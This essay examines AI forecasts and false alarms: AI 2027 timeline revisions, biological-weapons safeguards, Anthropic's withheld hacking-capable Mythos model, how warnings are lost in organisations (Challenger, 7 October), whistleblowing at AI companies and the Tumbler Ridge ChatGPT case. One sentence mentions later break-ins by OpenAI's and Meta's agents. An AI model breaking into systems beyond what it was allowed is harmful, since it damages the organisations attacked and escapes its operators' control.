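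In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that national policy rested on a fantasy and that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term. He also described Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, as angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

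AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives dated forecasts by two of the authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The distances in the table are calculated from their median forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Years away | Lifland's median for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 | 2060 | 39 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | 2050 | 28 |
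| January 2024 | 2027 | 3.5 | 2038 | 14.5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 6 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 | Start of 2035 | 9 |

Between the scenario's publication and Krishnan's complaint, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2028 to 2030. Newspapers made the change look bigger. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, objected that such reports compared the year it had previously considered most likely with a mid-range estimate from its new model.

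Krishnan had a much weaker case against the authors than he would have had against someone who told him that AGI was certain in 2027. The two-year shift was also a poor reason to relax, because a government that needs several years to prepare for AGI should act in much the same way whether AGI has even odds of arriving by 2028 or by 2030. The authors did not relax either, and in July 2026 the group called for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported.

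By then the forecasts were already shortening. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The sharp change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably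 arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Krishnan had left the White House by then. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that he would leave at the end of that month and found an institution for AI policy. An official who had removed AGI from a list of concerns in November 2025, because the best-known people predicting it were backing away from their predictions, would have had to put it back within a year.

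The return to the old date doesn't vindicate the scenario, which is still only a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, and worries that some people are overreacting. In Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not, while Erdil gave it about 20 percent.

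The scenario's smaller predictions can already be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. They had expected the best score on one programming test to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. They had also predicted that OpenAI's revenue would be 18 billion dollars a year, slightly below the actual 20 billion.

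The authors graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet that anyone can check. Their misses should also count a little against their later dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on tests. So far the authors seem to have been somewhat too early about 2025 and, by their own account, too cautious about late 2026. It is too early to call their main prediction a false alarm or a hit.

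### Safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against people who might use it to make biological weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI took a similar step in July with an agent built into ChatGPT, and likewise said it lacked definitive proof.

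Hong and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of that worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory, modelled on the steps of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

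This is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Those percentages represent four successes in one group and five in the other, so few that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. A later analysis that pooled the separate tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also cannot show how much the models would help a trained biologist.

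Even if the implied warning was a false alarm, the safeguards may still have been worth having. They cost the companies some money and annoyed some legitimate researchers, while a successful attack could kill a great many people. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance that the models would help an attacker was enough to justify the safeguards.

A company can go on saying indefinitely that it "cannot rule out" a danger. No experiment will prove that a model could never help anyone, and by the time Hong and colleagues published, the companies had moved on to newer models. The claim would be easier to believe if the company also named, in advance, a result that would persuade it to lift the safeguards.

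### Claude Mythos Preview

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by an AI 2027 co-author, had predicted the next scare. It argued that people would fear AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, partly because the models were improving so quickly at writing code.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public, because it could beat human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access so that they could repair their software first.

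This looked familiar to anyone who remembered GPT-2. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it announced that model. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, report that some industry experts wondered whether the claims were a marketing ploy. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the year before, said that people always had to ask whether its warnings were part of a "Chicken Little routine", but he thought the danger this time was "more on the real side" because a model that gets better at coding should also get better at finding flaws in code.

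Sacks had no wish to help Anthropic, so his concession is stronger evidence than praise from an ally would be. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave better evidence. It found that Mythos Preview was a "step up" from earlier models and could exploit systems with weak security.

The charge of hype persisted. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) quotes an unnamed industry figure with access to the project who thought some of Anthropic's public statements were exaggerated. He said that nobody could simply order the model to break into critical systems, and that it was "just a model that can do coding tasks better" than its predecessors. Anthropic replied that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the most serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 problems in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times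 as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A model can find thousands of flaws and still fail against a well-defended power station, and the British institute's finding was limited to weak systems. Part of Mozilla's tenfold increase may reflect a longer search. But Mozilla's engineers can examine and repair a flaw in Firefox, whatever they think of Anthropic's motives, whereas in 2019 OpenAI could point only to what people might do with fluent text.

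The warning about the model's ability was therefore largely accurate, though some of the language around it was probably inflated. As with Y2K, it is difficult to know whether an early public release would have caused serious harm, because the companies repaired flaws that attackers might have used. Clark also said that Mythos was not a "special model" and predicted that rivals would have similar ones within months. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Meta's agents later that year fit his forecast, though breaking into a careless organisation may take much less skill than Mythos had.

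The Examiner also repeats a longer list of supposed false alarms from Anthropic. One item is Amodei's warning in January 2026 that AI could halve the number of entry-level office jobs in one to five years. The article counters with a study in which companies that invested in AI were expanding their workforces, though it acknowledges that the data came from large companies that may have been growing anyway. It was much too early to call Amodei's warning false after six months.

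### How many false alarms are too many

People who accuse AI researchers of raising false alarms seldom name a dated prediction of catastrophe that failed. They more often cite a call for regulation. Geoffrey Hinton is often accused of this, but in 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, and that forecast cannot fail before 2043.

Others make a broader version of the charge by appealing to history. On the same panel as Roose, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo argued that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world. People mostly feared smaller harms. Victorian doctors suggested in medical journals that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after one killed a lineman in public. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer parallel.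 A man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop it, fearing it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly told him that he was wrong, whereas AI researchers are divided. The railway example still gives sceptics some support, because the doctors were credible experts and were mistaken.

Defenders of the warners also apply the cost-loss rule to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If losing a flock is 100 times as bad as running up the hill for nothing, villagers should accept up to 99 wasted trips for each real attack. A village that allows each lookout only one mistake will teach its lookouts to wait until they are certain. It would do better to score each lookout's full record of calls.

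That calculation assumes that the people who respond to the alarm own the sheep. Neighbours with only a few animals might lose ten times as much from an attack as from a wasted trip, so they should stop coming if fewer than one call in ten is real. If one call in 20 is real, the shepherd is right to shout even though the neighbours are right to stay at home. Similarly, someone whose job depends on AI, or who hopes it will find a cure for their illness, may refuse a pause that a researcher thinks would do little harm. If the danger is extinction, everyone's life is at stake, and the disagreement is again about how likely the catastrophe is.

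A warning can only be counted for or against someone's record if it can turn out wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the most alarmed AI researchers, has repeatedly declined to give a date for the catastrophe he warns of, since he thinks AI might improve itself into superintelligence at any point. If he is right, any date would be a guess. But someone with a groundless fear could also repeat an undated warning every year and never be proved wrong. Yudkowsky's arguments may still be good, but listeners can't use his record to judge them.

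A warner can be just as safe from being proved wrong if the date keeps moving. Kokotajlo's medians partly fit the pattern of the prophet whose doomsday is always five years off. In late 2022 he thought AGI was about four and a half years away, and in January 2026 he thought it was five, so AGI seemed no closer to him after three years of progress. Lifland's forecasts don't fit, since his median went from 39 years away to 9 in less than five years. Both men also publicly moved their dates later when their own model gave later dates, and were mocked for it. A prophet protecting his doomsday would have been slower to do that. This suggests that they are responding to evidence, though perhaps too strongly to each new piece.

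People who warn of AI catastrophe could answer much of this objection by saying when they would concede that they were wrong. They might agree that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists by 2035. Sceptics can also make claims that can be checked by a set date. Lunt published his predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he realised that he could not otherwise gloat at Christmas 2027, and Marcus's claim about Trump's second term can be checked in January 2029.

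Anthropic's prediction of AI of roughly this power by early 2027 will be tested within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the prediction to be clearly proven false by the middle of that year. It found it unclear how likely Anthropic thought the prediction was, because some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50 percent, while others are harder to interpret. If the AI doesn't arrive on time, Anthropic will have made a bad mistake if it meant 80 percent but hardly any if it meant 20 percent, and its wording leaves it room to claim it meant the lower figure.

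## How warnings are lost inside organizations

Anyone who doubts Anthropic's forecast can read its exact wording. But inside a company or an army, the person who has to act on a warning usually gets someone else's summary of it, and sometimes never hears of it. *Organizational filtering* is the softening, delay or loss of a warning as it passes through an organization to those who can act. It can happen even if everyone trusts the person who gave the warning.

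### How a warning shrinks on its way up

Suppose an engineer finds that seepage through a dam has risen from 20 to 35 litres a minute in three months. She estimates a 15 percent chance that the dam will fail this year, though she doubts one of her gauges. Her supervisor reports "elevated seepage, possible instrument fault". The regional manager, who looks after 40 dams, marks this one amber in a table, and the director reads that 39 dams are fine and one is under review. Nobody has lied, but the director never sees the engineer's estimate or the seepage figures.

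March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, a classic of management theory that first appeared in 1958, called this *uncertainty absorption*. People draw conclusions from evidence and then pass on the conclusions without the evidence. The director can't check whether amber was the right colour, so he has to decide how far he trusts the manager. The same process can exaggerate a danger, since a supervisor in a hurry might have written "dam unsafe". (Many researchers cite the book, but few have tested its claims.)

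People are reluctant to pass on bad news, which pushes the errors towards reassurance. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people were less willing to pass on a message when it contained bad news for the recipient, which they called the *MUM effect*, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to rule out other explanations, including any obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. Employees who fear for their jobs have a further reason to keep quiet.

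People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. People returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. If people in organizations behave the same way, the most important warnings are the least likely to be passed on.

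*It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people were just as reluctant to give bad news by text message or e-mail as face to face. Their reluctance seemed to come more from a private fear of upsetting the recipient than from a wish to look good. An anonymous hotline may do little about that fear, even though it protects an employee's career.

Managers also edit warnings to suit their own superiors, who want reports to be short and problems to come with solutions. A manager may wait a month before reporting a problem in his department, hoping to fix it first so that he doesn't have to admit to it. He usually succeeds, so he learns to wait the next time.

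### A third of warnings arrive

In a simple model, a warning must pass through five levels of an organization, and each level passes on 80 percent of the warnings it receives. Only about 33 percent (0.8⁵) reach the top, so about two-thirds are lost even though each level seems fairly conscientious.

A leader in such an organization should take little comfort from hearing no warnings. Suppose someone at the bottom always raises one warning if there is a danger and none otherwise. The leader will then hear nothing 67 percent of the time when the danger is real and 100 percent of the time when it is not, so silence should lower the leader's estimate of the odds of danger by only a third.

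The model is simplified. Warnings often arrive late or diluted instead of vanishing, and people who get no answer may repeat the warning or take it to someone above their boss. In the model, a second route to the top would raise the share of warnings that arrive from 33 to 55 percent, but only if the two routes fail independently. If the managers on both routes hold the same mistaken belief, the second route helps much less.

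The model also assumes that each level drops true and false warnings at the same rate, whereas a good filter drops a larger share of the false ones. The table follows 1,000 warnings through five levels, assuming 100 are about real dangers.

| What each level passes on | Real warnings that arrive | False warnings that arrive | Share of arrivals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
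| 80% of all warnings | 33 | 295 | 10% |
| 95% of real ones, 60% of false ones | 77 | 70 | 52% |

A leader who spent ten minutes on each warning would need 167 hours to read all 1,000, but only about 25 hours to read the 147 that survive the good filter. More than half of those would be worth the time. Even as a junior official, Betts could not read everything that reached him, so somebody has to choose what a president reads. Five levels of staff with fairly ordinary judgement can choose well, provided they judge whether a warning is true rather than whether it is welcome.

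The filter loses 23 real warnings out of 100. That may be acceptable for warnings about faulty photocopiers but not for warnings about dams, so the most serious warnings need a way to bypass the filter. The bypass will soon be overloaded if everyone considers their own warning that serious.

### Chains that amplify alarm

People who pass a message along don't always play down the danger. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) set up 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed, and then talked about it with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on.

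In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all distorted. After the first two steps, each remaining piece had about a 20 percent chance of being lost at each step, which happens to be the loss rate in the five-level model.

The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that about 24 percent of the negative statements remained by the tenth person in a chain, compared with 11 percent of the positive ones. Listeners also shifted their view of the risk towards the tone of what they heard, so people could still pass on the worry after most of the evidence had been lost.

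This seems to contradict the story of the dam, but prior beliefs may explain the difference. Participants tended to worry about chemicals in food and cosmetics before anyone mentioned triclosan. Those who thought triclosan was riskier tended to drop reassuring statements, while those who were less worried tended to drop alarming ones. In computer simulations of the process, even a neutral message shifted towards the group's initial view.

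We would therefore expect an organization of confident people to filter out alarm and a group of frightened people to amplify it. This prediction is based on a study of strangers who were paid 15 euros each, had no boss and no career at stake, and discussed only one chemical. But it fits the cases of NASA and the Israeli army, where most people in the chain shared a reassuring belief.

### The Challenger launch

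The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, concluded that the officials who made the final decision would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

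The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but engineers found erosion on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how they came to accept it. They studied the damage, calculated that a ring could survive more, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they judged it against the new standard instead of the original one. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. Every safe return seemed to confirm the engineers' judgement. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

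Some people had not grown used to the damage. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his company's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". When forecasters predicted a freezing night before the launch, Boisjoly and his colleagues held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, and recommended delaying the launch until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C). That was the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight, which had suffered the worst leak.

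Marshall's managers strongly disagreed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. He and others pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. The most senior of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the company's objection to the launch without the engineers' agreement.

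The engineers' evidence was stronger than they showed. Both sides had looked only at flights with O-ring damage, and damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The summary had left out the undamaged flights because nothing had gone wrong on them. The Commission added those flights. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had damage, while all four flights at 63°F or below did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300.

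The warning then stopped at Marshall. Thiokol was the lowest of four levels of launch approval, followed by Marshall, the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and NASA headquarters. Mulloy and his superior Stanley Reinartz spoke that night to the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in rough seas, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later told the Commission that he regarded the matter as settled at his level. The Commission was troubled by what it saw as Marshall's habit of containing serious problems instead of reporting them upwards.

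However, headquarters had received a briefing on O-ring erosion in August 1985, which the Commission judged detailed enough to require action before the next flight. Filtering explains why top officials did not hear about the argument on the night before the launch, but not why they let flights continue for five months after the briefing.

Vaughan and the Commission agree on most of the facts but draw different lessons. The Commission blamed a flawed decision process in which managers failed to pass on what they knew. Vaughan argues that the managers followed the rules, which did not require them to report a dispute that the contractor had withdrawn, and that the engineers' case looked weak by the standards everybody had been using. Better managers might have saved the crew if the Commission is right, but if Vaughan is right, most managers in those jobs would have done the same.

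The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003 supports Vaughan. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and several engineers wanted spy satellites to photograph the damage. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that the leader of the mission management team never learned of three requests for pictures. NASA withdrew one of the requests, and an official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force agency.

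NASA had reorganized its safety work after Challenger, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organization. Instead, it found one "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust programme. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes a passage in which the board listed, for both accidents, "concerns not voiced" and information that managers had dropped from briefings. Different people had repeated the failure 17 years after Challenger. The board's findings are not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, though, because she helped with its report.

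### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. In November the *New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack. The document, about 40 pages long, described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas followed it closely. The Israelis had code-named the plan Jericho Wall and circulated it widely among military and intelligence leaders, most of whom thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities.

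In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a day-long Hamas exercise matched Hamas's attack plan. According to e-mails seen by the *New York Times*, a colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and suggested waiting patiently. She replied that it was a plan to start a war. The colonel discounted the warning, since he received it and rejected it. For the generals above him, who depended on his judgement, the effect was the same as if the warning had been filtered out before it reached them.

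The Israeli army's surveillance soldiers, mostly young women doing their military service, watched the border on screens from bases such as Nahal Oz. Survivors and former members of the unit told reporters that in the months before the October 7 attack they had reported Hamas fighters rehearsing raids, drones near the fence and strangers studying it, and that their superiors dismissed the reports. Each report described one stretch of fence on one day, so the activity in it could easily look routine. Reading the reports alongside Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan, would have made their significance clearer, but the plan was secret, and few of the soldiers are likely to have heard of it.

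The army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had for years believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war, and had treated the plan as an aspiration. On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had switched on dozens of phones with Israeli SIM cards. It had seen similar signs before, and no attack had followed. Senior officers, including the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, discussed the evidence before dawn and asked for more information. They did not put the border on full alert, partly because they feared exposing an intelligence source.

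Halevi therefore learned of the last warning in time to do something, though not much. The surveillance soldiers' reports probably fit the filtering explanation best. The evidence on the final night did reach the top, but the officers there interpreted it through the same belief that had shaped the handling of Jericho Wall. Better channels would have brought them more reports, but they already thought they knew what Hamas wanted.

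An army that investigates itself also has a stake in what it finds. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers, appointed by the new chief of staff and led by Major General Sami Turgeman, judged some of the army's inquiries inadequate. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office has said that he never saw the plan before the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the officers who failed to prevent the attack have an interest in showing that politicians knew as much as they did.

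### Warnings inside AI companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and he later sent it to members of the board. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the company gave him a formal warning for this. He also said that when the company fired him in April 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason.

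OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner, saying he had shared internal information with outside researchers in a document. He says he had removed anything sensitive from it. A spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the motive. Nobody stopped the memo from reaching the board, but a colleague who believed Aschenbrenner's account would have hesitated to send one of her own.

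In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he had not known about the clause that allowed it to, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

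The agreements made silence much weaker evidence. Suppose ten people who have each seen a serious danger leave a company, and each has a 30 percent chance of speaking out if free to do so. The chance that all ten stay silent is then about 3 percent, so their silence would be strong evidence against such a danger. If the agreements cut each person's chance of speaking out to 3 percent, all ten will stay silent about 74 percent of the time, and their silence is very weak evidence. Before May 2024, most outsiders didn't know to make this correction.

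Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained clauses like OpenAI's, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to speak about it and to raise safety concerns. The same month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could also discourage staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process.

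In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

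The letter says that staff know of serious risks that are unknown to the public, but it gives no example, because confidentiality agreements would have covered the strongest examples. Readers could judge the proposed rules, but they could not tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had ignored a credible warning.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The case is the best-documented example of an AI company's staff deciding whether to pass on a warning about loss of life, though the warning concerned one user rather than AI catastrophe.

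O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers considered referring it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold, so OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her.

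The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Summaries of its report differ on who decided against it. Fortune (2026) writes that the group did, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. The reviewers may have discounted their own alarm, or they may have wanted to call the police and been refused by a superior.

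According to Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled it. One complaint makes this claim about the department's head, Chris Lehane, "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part.

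Both sides have a great deal to gain from being believed, so the company's records matter more than either side's word. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company also tried and failed to keep the shooter's chats sealed. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits and would resist disclosure even if the records supported its account, so its reluctance is only weak evidence against it. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone.

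There are serious reasons for OpenAI to keep a high threshold for reporting users to the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many write about violence because they are angry, ill or working on a novel. OpenAI has said that an unexpected visit from the police can distress people. When the Canadian government threatened a new law, experts interviewed for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution because of the risk to privacy. If people learn that a chatbot reports them, some who might have accepted help will stop confiding in it.

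Even so, "credible and imminent" seems a strict test for a precaution as small as a police referral. If preventing a mass shooting were worth 5,000 needless police visits, the cost-loss rule would justify a referral whenever the chance of a shooting was above one in 5,000. A user can easily exceed that threshold without naming a target or a date. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for this reason, and O'Leary writes that it would refer the same account today. Altman apologised to the town. Judging the original decision fairly would still require knowing how many similar accounts the reviewers saw that year whose owners harmed nobody, which OpenAI has not published.

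### Judging the remedies by results

After OpenAI changed its criteria, it reported over 200 cases to the authorities between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not give a figure for an earlier quarter or say how many led to charges. The figure shows that these warnings were passed outside the company, but not how many of them were correct.

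One of the two cases that OpenAI cited concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The company told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the warning reached people who could act on it without half of the conversation. OpenAI promises a first safety report in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

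California has gone furthest in protecting staff who warn of larger dangers. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone at the company with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share reports with their directors at least every quarter. In the five-level model, where each level passes on 80 percent of warnings, a channel that replaced all five levels with one such step would raise the share that arrive from 33 to 80 percent.

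However, SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who found a problem might have to rely on older laws. SB 53 also defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It probably would not have protected the reviewers who worried about Van Rootselaar.

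In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel through which people can anonymously report breaches of the EU's AI Act. EU law has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation since August 2026. Like the older laws that the 2024 letter criticised, these measures help less when a company is doing something dangerous that no rule forbids than when it has broken a rule.

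Companies have also begun to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. OpenAI released its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. A published policy lets staff and outsiders check what a company has promised, but it doesn't show whether anyone has used the policy or what happened to those who did.

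There is little public evidence so far that any of these channels has carried an important warning. Because reports are confidential, outsiders may not be able to tell an unused channel from a successful one. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring California's attorney general to publish anonymous summary figures every year from 2027. But staff might file many reports because their companies are dangerous or because they trust the channel, and few because they have nothing to report or are afraid.

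Evidence from other industries is mixed. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of American companies and found that firms with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Companies that encourage reports may also be better run, which could explain some of the difference. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined large American corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job, even though many of these employees already had some legal protection.

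## When believing the warning is costly to the recipient

A warning that reaches the right person may still fail because that person has a lot to lose by believing it. The cost of acting should affect what the recipient does. Suppose a mayor is warned that the dam above her town may fail, and a flood would cause a loss of 100. If moving the town costs 10, she should move it once the chance of a flood reaches 10 percent, and if moving costs 20, she should wait until the chance reaches 20 percent. But the cost of moving is no evidence about the state of the dam, so she would be counting it twice if she also lowered her estimate of the danger.

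### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people often doubt a problem because they dislike its solution. In one of their experiments, Americans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then read about a possible remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, 55 percent did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014).

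Liberals did something similar with crime. When the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. If 30 Republicans had read each version of the climate text, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. Some participants may also have used the temperature question to protest against the tax, without changing their minds about the climate.

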